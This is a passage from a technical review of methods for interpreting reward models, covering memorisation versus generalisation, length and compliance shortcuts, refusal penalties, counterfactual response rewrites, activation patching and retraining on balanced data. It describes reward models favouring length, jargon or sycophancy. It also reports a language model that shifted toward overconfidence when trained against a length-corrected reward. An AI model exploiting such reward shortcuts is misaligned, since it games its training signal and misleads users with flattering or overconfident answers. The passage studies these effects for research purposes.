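| First wave | 2 | 6 | 42 | 37 |
| Second wave | 13 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Education and recruitment wave are nearly the same variable here. Only about 15 users in the first wave (2%) had at most a secondary education, and only about 8 in the second (1%) had some post-secondary education. These groups are too small to separate the two variables reliably.

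The study design casts doubt on Verhoeven and colleagues' conclusion that the reward models memorise this trait. Each run leaves out about a fifth of the users, so most people from the second wave remain in the training data of every run. If the models learned something typical of this group, it would also help them with the members left out, which would raise TG. CM measures only what is lost when a particular person's pairs are missing. The group's high CM therefore suggests that the models memorised individual people or choices because they had not learned a useful rule for the group.

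Less consistent choices would produce much the same numbers. No rule predicts a random choice, so TG would be low, and training on the pair would raise TM, but not necessarily to the level of other pairs. The inconsistency could come from less careful answers, different recruitment conditions or preferences outside the feature list. If enough people judged the same prompts, comparing how consistent their choices were in each wave would help test this explanation.

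The same reasoning applies to model identity in PRISM. All 21 models appear in every run, so what the reward models learn about one model's style carries over to unseen pairs. CM detects exceptions to such a shortcut but not the shortcut itself. The shortcut would cause problems only with a new model, so Verhoeven and colleagues recommend benchmarks that hold out whole response models or groups of users.

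### Length, compliance and refusals

In PRISM, the complexity block matters more than twice as much on unseen pairs as on seen ones. The models do better on unseen pairs when the chosen response is longer or more complex, and CM is higher when it is shorter or simpler. Verhoeven and colleagues infer that the models apply "longer is better" to new pairs and memorise the training pairs that break this rule. The brief chosen responses that their autoencoder linked to high CM also support this inference.

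The evidence from COMMUNITY is less clear. The Shapley values for TG rise with the number of tokens (a correlation of 0.43), but fall with the number of sentences (−0.30), the number of distinct words (−0.24) and the average sentence length (−0.58). Length affects the surrogate's output there, but greater length does not consistently raise it.

In PRISM, the TG slope is 0.30 for full compliance and 0.39 for partial compliance, which suggests that the models favour both. The two effects nearly cancel when the chosen response complies fully and the rejected one partly, because the full-compliance feature is then +1 and the partial-compliance feature is −1.

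| Chosen response complies fully, rejected response partly | TM | TG |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.18 − 0.14 = 0.04 | 0.30 − 0.39 = −0.09 |
| COMMUNITY | 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03 | 0.09 − 0.08 = 0.01 |

Slopes are averages, so interactions between the features could change these totals somewhat, but the totals give no sign that the models favour full over partial compliance. In COMMUNITY, nearly all differences in compliance are between full and partial compliance, so the dataset offers little support for an overgeneralised compliance rule. In PRISM, the large effects must come mainly from comparisons with responses that have neither label. Those responses include refusals and possibly greetings or blank replies, so some of the compliance effect may be an effect of very short responses.

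Verhoeven and colleagues also conclude that the models generalise naturally to complying responses but have to memorise refusals. The PRISM slopes support this conclusion better for related features than for refusals themselves.

| Feature of the response | TM | TG | CM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −0.07 | −0.12 | 0.02 |
| Disclaimer | −0.12 | −0.21 | 0.11 |
| Comments on itself as an AI | −0.11 | −0.22 | 0.11 |

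On unseen pairs, the models do worse when the person preferred a response with any of these features. Training on the pair removes about half this effect for disclaimers and self-comments. For refusals, the published CM slope is close to zero, although subtracting the other two slopes gives 0.05. COMMUNITY has too few refusals to settle this.

### How much of the shrinkage is mechanical?

Verhoeven and colleagues treat a larger MAV for TG than for TM as a sign of overgeneralisation. But the effect of any feature on a probability shrinks as the probability approaches 1, and most seen pairs have scores close to 1.

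Suppose length has the same effect on the reward gap before and after training on a pair. Before training, the gap is 1.2 if the chosen response is longer and −0.4 if it is shorter. Training on the pair adds 2.5 in both cases.

| | Gap, chosen longer | Gap, chosen shorter | Difference in gap | p, chosen longer | p, chosen shorter | Difference in p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen | 1.2 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
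| Seen | 3.7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.09 |

The effect of length falls by about three quarters on the probability scale, even though the models reward length exactly as much as before. An analyst who compared only the probabilities would wrongly conclude that training had made length less important on seen pairs.

The block values suggest a general effect of this kind. In both datasets, the MAV for TM is about 0.4 to 0.65 times the MAV for TG in all six blocks that describe the response text. The values for emotion and dialogue acts shrink too, although nobody has proposed that reward models follow a simple rule about them. In PRISM, the values for complexity and the rule-based features shrink somewhat more than those for emotion, dialogue acts and politeness. There may therefore be an additional effect specific to length and compliance, but it is much smaller than the raw difference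 between TM and TG.

If the published values are already in log-odds, the flattening of the probability curve can't be the cause, because log-odds have no upper limit. The training loss would still produce some shrinkage. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the gradient with respect to the gap has a magnitude of 0.60 at a gap of −0.4 and 0.23 at a gap of 1.2, so pairs that start with smaller gaps catch up. Unlike the flattening of the curve, this is a real change in the rewards, and it fits the claim that the models memorise exceptions.

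However, it does not show that the rule behind the exceptions is superficial. Suppose that a reward model recognises correct answers and that people usually prefer them. Unseen pairs will then have high scores when the chosen answer is correct and low scores when it is wrong. Training on the pairs will raise the low scores most, and correctness will have a larger MAV for TG than for TM. The attributions would look just like those for length, even though the model should reward correctness.

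The analyst should therefore repeat the analysis with reward gaps. The gaps in each run are first divided by their standard deviation on a fixed set of held-out pairs, so that runs with larger rewards don't dominate. Each pair's gap is then averaged separately over the seen runs and the unseen runs. This is better than converting TM and TG into log-odds afterwards. For example, if two runs give gaps of 0 and 4, the average gap is 2, but the average probability is 0.74, which corresponds to log-odds of only 1.05. If length then has the same effect on seen and unseen gaps, the shrinkage came from the probability scale. If the effect is still smaller on seen pairs, training reduced it.

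Establishing that a rule is *over*generalised also requires a comparison with human choices. Take 100 unseen pairs in which one response is at least 50 tokens longer, and suppose that people chose the longer response in 60 of them. If TG averages 0.75 on those 60 pairs and 0.35 on the other 40, the average probability that the models give to the longer response is

(60 × 0.75 + 40 × 0.65) / 100 = 0.71

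The models would then favour length by 11 points more than people do. If the average were about 0.60, they would be using length roughly as much as the data justify, even though they still did worse on pairs where the shorter response won. Verhoeven and colleagues do not report this comparison, but they could make it with the scores they already have. The analyst should repeat it for different sizes of length difference, because overuse in one range can cancel underuse in another.

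A rule that the models overuse might not come from the preference pairs either. Christian and colleagues showed that reward models inherit biases from the language models they start from. All the reward models in the main experiment start from the same 1B language model, so they could share a bias toward certain responses before preference training, which would affect TG in every run. Using a base model from another developer would show whether this bias persists. The 3B check could not show this because the 3B model belongs to the same family as the 1B model.

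### Matching attributions to explanations

Verhoeven and colleagues describe their results as associations and say that showing causation would require controlled edits to the models' internal representations. They also leave open whether the patterns hold for reward models that learn from AI feedback, or for methods such as direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

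The table lists the main combinations of TM and TG attributions with the explanations an analyst should consider for each.

| TM | TG | Example | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | User margin | Training memorises these pairs more; the loss gives them extra weight; people contradict each other on the remaining pairs |
| Small | Large, positive | Length in PRISM | The models overuse a rule and memorise exceptions; the rule is sound but has exceptions; scores near 1 hide an unchanged effect |
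| Small | Large, negative | Non-English responses | People's choices break a rule, and the models memorise them; choices of this kind are less predictable |
| Negative | More negative | At most secondary education | This group chooses less consistently; the feature list omits what it cares about; the trait stands for recruitment wave |
| Large | Large, but in different pairs | Model identity | The models use a shortcut and memorise exceptions; the feature reflects real quality; it also marks similar responses |
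| Similar | Similar | None of the main findings | The models apply one rule to seen and unseen pairs, which may be sound, a shortcut or inherited from the base model |
| Small | Small | Sycophancy block | The feature has little influence; it is too rare to matter on average; the labels are unreliable |

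## Testing an attribution by changing responses or training data

When a surrogate gives length a large share, it suggests two causal claims: that the reward model scores a response higher because it is longer, and that the model learned this from training pairs in which the longer response won. The first can be true while the second is false, for example if the reward model's preference for long responses came from its base language model. Changing responses and scoring them again tests the first claim, while changing the training pairs and retraining the model tests the second.

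### Rewriting a response twice

The obvious check on behaviour is to compare the average reward of responses that have a feature with the average for those that lack it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, explain why this fails. If the negative responses in a dataset also contain more typos, the comparison mixes the effect of typos with the effect of sentiment. It can show a large difference even for a reward model that ignores sentiment. They define the effect of a feature as

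effect = average of [r(x, y with the feature) − r(x, y without it)]

where the two versions of y are identical in every other respect. Datasets do not contain such versions, so a language model has to write them, with instructions such as "Rewrite this response to express negative sentiment and change nothing else."

The language model changes other things anyway. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos, whatever feature it is supposed to change. RATE deals with this by rewriting twice:

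1. Label each response for whether it has the feature.
2. Have a language model switch the feature and leave the rest alone.
3. Have it switch the feature back, starting from the rewritten text.
4. Score the two rewritten texts, and subtract the score of the one without the feature from the score of the one with it.
5. Average these differences over all responses.

Suppose that a response hedges and contains typos, and that hedging costs 0.3 points of reward and the typos cost 0.5.

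| Text | Hedges | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | 1.2 |
| Rewrite | no | no | 2.0 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | yes | no | 1.7 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −0.8, which includes the effect of the typos as well as that of hedging. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of hedging, −0.3, because neither has typos.

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under two main conditions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must simply add to the feature's effect. Both conditions are doubtful for length. A language model can hardly add a hundred words without adding content, or remove a hundred without losing some, so the unwanted changes depend on direction and will not cancel. The instruction also determines what "longer" means, since a response can be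 padded with repetition or extended with detail. Both versions are worth running and reporting separately.

RATE can also give separate averages for responses that originally had the feature and those that did not, and the two averages may differ. For example, Zhao and colleagues found that the curve of score against length flattens as responses get longer, so lengthening a short response would raise its score far more than shortening a very long one would lower it.

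RATE never uses the score of the original text, which helps on seen pairs. A reward model may have memorised a training response by its exact wording, but both rewrites are new to it, so the estimate mostly reflects the model's general rule. An analyst could measure the memorised part by comparing the scores of the original and the rewrite of the rewrite, which should have the same features. Suppose the second rewrite scores 1.5 points below the original in runs that trained on the pair, but only 0.2 points below in runs that did not. Then about 1.3 points depended on wording that the rewriting removed.

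### Edits that reverse a preference

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) looked for edits that change which of two responses a reward model prefers. They used 15 attributes, such as harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picked out the relevant words in both responses. It then made the higher-scoring response worse on that attribute, or the lower-scoring one better, by changing mainly those words. An edit that reverses the preference is called a counterfactual, and one that does not is called a semifactual.

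The method was tested on three small reward models from OpenAssistant, using 150 comparisons from each of three datasets. It found a preference-reversing edit for both responses in 69% of comparisons from Anthropic's harmlessness data, 80% from its helpfulness data and 33% from HelpSteer2, a dataset with much longer responses. The better of two baselines did so in 26%, 21% and 4%. Part of this advantage is expected, because the baselines' edits were not aimed in the direction that would reverse the preference.

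Jiang and colleagues then calculated how often changing each attribute reversed a preference, using up to 500 comparisons per dataset. When they worsened the higher-scoring responses in the harmlessness data, the only one of the three models that had trained on that data was most sensitive to harmlessness, to whether the response avoided answering, and to two related attributes. Its ranking of the 15 attributes had a Kendall's τ of only 0.16 and 0.10 with the other two models' rankings, which had a τ of 0.68 with each other.

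This agrees with SEAL's regression, in which the weight on harmlessness changed from negative to positive between two OpenAssistant models, apparently two of the three that Jiang and colleagues tested. In this case, at least, a linear surrogate built on named features and direct edits to responses lead to the same conclusion. The two models have the same architecture but different training data, so comparing them also gives some evidence of where the behaviour came from, though only at the level of a whole dataset.

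Editing responses can reveal differences between reward models that their original scores don't show. In one example, two models preferred a response that withheld private information about a phone number. One model reversed its preference when GPT-4o made the response less assertive, less appropriate or less relevant. The other reversed its preference only when the edits made the response less sensitive or less informative.

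The reversal rate is a poor measure of how much a feature matters. An edit that lowers the higher-scoring response's score by 1.0 point reverses the order of a pair with a gap of 0.8, but not one with a gap of 1.2. The average change in score is better for comparison with an attribution. Each edit is also a single rewrite, so the result includes the effects of unintended changes such as corrected typos.

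Revel and colleagues took a less targeted approach in SEAL. They had a small language model, Mistral 7B, change the style of a random 1% of the hh-rlhf pairs while keeping the meaning, and then labelled the rewritten texts. They analysed only pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels had not changed. The later reward model agreed with the human choice on 71% of the rewritten pairs, compared with 74% of the original dataset. They then used a logistic regression to relate new disagreements to changes in the labels.

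Only changes in sentiment had a significant effect. The odds of a new disagreement were 1.13 times as high when the chosen response became less positive, and 1.12 times as high when the rejected response became more positive. (The paper's text says "chosen" in both cases, but its symbol in the second refers to the rejected response, which also makes more sense.) These effects are small, since odds 1.13 times as high would raise a 10% chance to about 11%. Eloquence had a weight of 0.81 in the original regression but no significant effect here. The weight may have partly reflected other qualities, or the rewriting may have changed too few eloquence labels.

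### Comparing the effect with human preference

A reward model's sensitivity to a feature may be justified, so Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, collected human judgements of the same edited responses. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 prompts for each. For each prompt, they used the RATE procedure to produce two versions of a response, one of which exaggerated the feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

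The tests covered four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference data, and three language models acting as judges. The models preferred the version with list formatting in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. The preference for lists was stronger, but people also liked them, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. The disagreement rate averaged 39.4% across the five features. With 100 pairs per feature, the rate for any one feature has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

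Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one response used jargon, people had chosen that response 54.4% of the time. This slight imbalance in the data accompanied a strong preference in the models, as would be expected from an overgeneralised heuristic. Across the edited pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's preference and −0.12 with human preference. The study does not establish that the imbalance caused the models' preference, which they could have acquired elsewhere.

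An analyst could test Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models for an overgeneralised length rule in the same way, by exaggerating the length of unseen responses and asking people to judge the altered responses.

### When attribution and intervention disagree

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared attributions with interventions inside two widely used reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, each with 8 billion parameters. The score is a weighted sum of the final hidden representation, which is the sum of the outputs of 64 components, two in each of 32 layers, so each component's direct contribution to the score can be calculated exactly. The intervention, activation patching, replaces one component's output for the preferred response with its output for the other response, then reruns the rest of the model and records how the score changes.

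If direct contributions predicted these effects, ranking the 64 components by contribution or by effect would give much the same order. The rank correlations were as follows, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Reward model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | 0.125 | 0.075 | −0.027 |

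In the helpfulness pair for Skywork-Reward, the last layer made the largest direct contribution (5.60 points), but patching the first layer had the largest effect (30.31 points). An early component acts mostly through later layers, and its direct contribution excludes that influence. Patching the first layer also comes close to swapping one response for the other, so a large effect is expected. Each correlation comes from a single preference pair, as Nadaf acknowledges, so the numbers are rough.

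This result does not show that surrogates built on response features are wrong. Such a surrogate describes how the score varies with properties of the text. A change in length passes through every component before it affects the score, so the surrogate includes indirect effects, which the layer-by-layer sum omits. Its main weakness is that the effect it attributes to length may come from a correlated feature.

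The result shows that shares can add up exactly to a score and still fail to predict the effect of a change. Shapley values also add up exactly, so this property is not evidence of causation. The corresponding test for a surrogate would use hundreds of responses, rank the named features by weight and by RATE effect, and correlate the two rankings.

Verhoeven and colleagues suggest controlled edits to a model's internal representations as the way to show causation, but these edits also need care. Nadaf found directions in the hidden representation that stand for concepts such as verbosity, added multiples of them, and measured the change in score. In Skywork-Reward, adding "confidence" raised the score by 0.77 points per unit, but adding "hedging", nearly its opposite, raised it by 0.71. The directions probably share something other than the concepts they are named after, whereas with edits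 to the text, a reader can at least inspect what was changed.

### Changing labels, pairs and weights

Movva and colleagues used their autoencoder to find a feature in Chatbot Arena data that separates refusals of harmful requests from responses that comply. People on the site voted heavily against the refusals. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the pairs in which this feature was strongest, then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the modified data.

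Reversing 1,000 labels raised the model's accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 from 8.9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2%. Scores on the other subjects, such as mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error. Movva and colleagues note that a feature can have this effect even if it didn't cause the human choices, because a model can learn from any feature that correlates with them.

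The experiment shows that these pairs can control how the model treats refusals. It gives weaker evidence about where the original behaviour came from, because reversing a label removes the original training signal and also adds the opposite one. Deleting the 1,000 pairs would separate these effects. If safety accuracy then rose to around 25%, the model had learned to penalise refusals from those pairs; if it stayed near 9%, the model had also learned this from other pairs.

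Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs instead. They took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response, and kept the original chosen response as the winner. After further training on these pairs, the average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in general accuracy. The average hides opposite results:

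| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

In every new pair, the response with the feature loses. Training on these pairs helps if the model overvalues the feature, but the model already valued formatting as much as people did, so the new pairs made it undervalue formatting. Adding such pairs before comparing the model with people is therefore risky.

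*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces CROME, a method that doesn't require naming the shortcuts. CROME has a language model list the qualities that matter for each prompt, such as accuracy, and then write versions of a response that are better or worse on one of them. This gives new pairs with a known winner. CROME also attaches pairs of responses to an unrelated prompt and labels them as ties. A reward model that rewards length would still score the longer response higher, and the tie label penalises this.

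On the original RewardBench, CROME raised average accuracy from 79.1% to 85.5% for a 9-billion-parameter reward model that scores each response separately. Srivastava and colleagues also trained a version that compares two responses directly. On questions where the correct response was at least 100 tokens shorter, its accuracy was 83.2%, compared with 63.5% after standard training. The language model had listed conciseness as one of its qualities, so some of the new pairs rewarded a more concise version of a response. This is good evidence that training data can weaken a rule that favours longer responses. But CROME changes many features at once, so the improvement doesn't show which of them the original model relied on.

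A third option is to keep the pairs and change how much each one counts. In Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, simple rules neutralise the formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases of the chosen response. The more this changes the reward gap, the less the pair counts:

weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

Here s is the average size of the change in the gap, plus a penalty if the preference reverses. A pair whose gap changes by 0.3 without reversing has a weight of 0.7. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where superficial cues are a poor guide, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one.

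When the weights were calculated only once, before training, the smaller model's accuracy was 38.5%, worse than with no weights. Liu and colleagues explain that the model has not yet formed its shortcuts at that stage, so the weights reduce the influence of the wrong pairs. Updating the weights more often gave steadily better results. A model's reliance on a feature can thus change during training, and an attribution computed for a finished model may not describe an earlier checkpoint or a retrained model.

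### Suppressing one feature can strengthen another

A correction that works on a test set may cause a new problem once a language model trains against the corrected reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted a length penalty from a reward model's scores and used the result to train a 3-billion-parameter language model. They compared no penalty with penalties of 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens, running each setting four times.

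| Measure | Lowest value of penalty (none) | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without a penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the decline. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure to raise the score had moved from length to confidence. Part of this may have a simpler cause, since hedging takes words and a penalty on words discourages it. In either case, an analyst who measured only length would have judged the correction a success.

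They also prove that no measurement on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem elsewhere, even if the analyst knows the true quality of every response. The outcome also depends on the language model that will be trained against the reward, which the fixed set doesn't describe. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift. They recommend using the corrected reward to select responses from, or to train, at least two different language models, and recording length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

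This experiment corrected the reward and did not change the preference data. It did not test whether balancing a feature in the training pairs has the same side effect, but there is a similar reason for concern. If length and formatting both predict the human choice, formatting becomes more useful to a reward model that can no longer use length.

### Balancing a feature and retraining on the same subsets

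The studies above test a reward model's behaviour or the effect of its training data, but not whether attributions for training and held-out pairs change as predicted. One experiment could test all three for length in PRISM.

1. Sort the pairs by how much the two responses differ in length. In each group, delete pairs at random until the longer response wins exactly half of them. If it wins 60 of 100, for instance, delete 20 of the 60.
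2. Make a control dataset by deleting the same number of pairs from each group regardless of which response won. In the example, about 12 of the 60 and 8 of the 40 would go, so the longer response would still win 60%.
3. Train 25 reward models on each dataset, with the same user splits, starting weights and settings as in the original study.
4. Measure TM and TG for the pairs that are in both datasets, fit new surrogates and compute Shapley values with the same background sample. Repeat the analysis with reward gaps, to avoid the flattening of probabilities near 1.
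5. Estimate the effect of length with RATE in both sets of models.

Deleting pairs is better than reversing labels here, because reversing labels adds preferences that nobody expressed. Reweighting would keep every pair, but it would train the models harder on some pairs than on others, which would change TM directly.

In the earlier worked example, length had a weight of 0.10 for TG and 0.02 for TM, and therefore −0.08 for CM. If the models learned the length rule from the imbalance, training on the balanced data might change these weights to 0.02, 0.01 and −0.01. Most of the change would be in TG, and the models would have less need to memorise short chosen responses. Other results would suggest other explanations.

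| Effect of length on unseen pairs, balanced compared with control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Close to zero | The models learned the rule from the imbalance |
| Unchanged | The rule comes from the base model or from a correlated feature |
| Smaller, while the effect of another feature grows | The models have replaced one shortcut with another |
| Smaller for TG, but unchanged in the RATE test | The surrogate's attribution reflected something other than length |

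The comparison can be fairly precise, because each balanced run has a control run with the same users. Regressing the reward gap on length difference, using only each run's unseen pairs, gives a slope for every run and so 25 matched differences in slope. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, their average has a standard error of about 0.02. The true standard error is somewhat larger, because the runs share most of their training data.

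None of the studies described here ran this experiment. Verhoeven and colleagues measured TM and TG but did not balance a feature and retrain. Bharadwaj and colleagues came closest. They changed the training data and then measured the models' preferences again with edited responses, but they did not compare seen with unseen pairs, and their new pairs worked against each feature instead of balancing it.

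### Holding out response models and groups of users

Some features are difficult to edit. A language model can only roughly imitate another model's style, and rewriting a response cannot change the education of the person who chose between the responses. For these features, an analyst can instead change which pairs the reward model is trained and tested on.

Srivastava and colleagues justify such splits by assuming that the link between real quality and preference would stay the same if different people judged the responses or different models wrote them, while accidental correlations might change. A reward model that has learned about quality should therefore score a new model's responses more accurately than one that relies on familiar styles.

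In PRISM, an analyst could hold out four of the 21 response models by removing every pair that contains a response from any of them. Of the 210 combinations of two different models, 136 contain none of the four, so if all combinations are equally common, the reward model would train on about 65% of these pairs. Another 68 combinations contain one held-out model and 6 contain two. Pairs with two held-out models are the most informative, because the reward model has not been trained on either style, but they make up under 3% of the total. Rotating the held-out models over several runs would provide more such pairs. Models from the same developer may have similar styles, so they should be held out together.

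One reward model is trained without any responses from the held-out models, and a control is trained on the same number of pairs with all 21 response models included. Both are tested on the same pairs. If the first is much less accurate than the control, training on the held-out models' styles was helping the control.

A similar split could settle the question about education in COMMUNITY. Almost all users with at most a secondary education joined in the second recruitment wave, which made up about 14% of users. An analyst could leave out the whole wave and compare the results with those from runs that leave out the same number of first-wave users plus only a few from the second wave. If TG for second-wave users is lower when the whole wave is missing, the models had learned something specific to that group. If TG is the same, the models had not learned anything specific to the group, and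 its low scores more likely reflect either less consistent choices or preferences that the models failed to learn.

Neither split detects a shortcut that predicts preferences equally well on training and held-out pairs. If people prefer longer responses whichever model wrote them, a reward model that relies on length will do just as well on responses from a new model, and only editing the responses will reveal that reliance.
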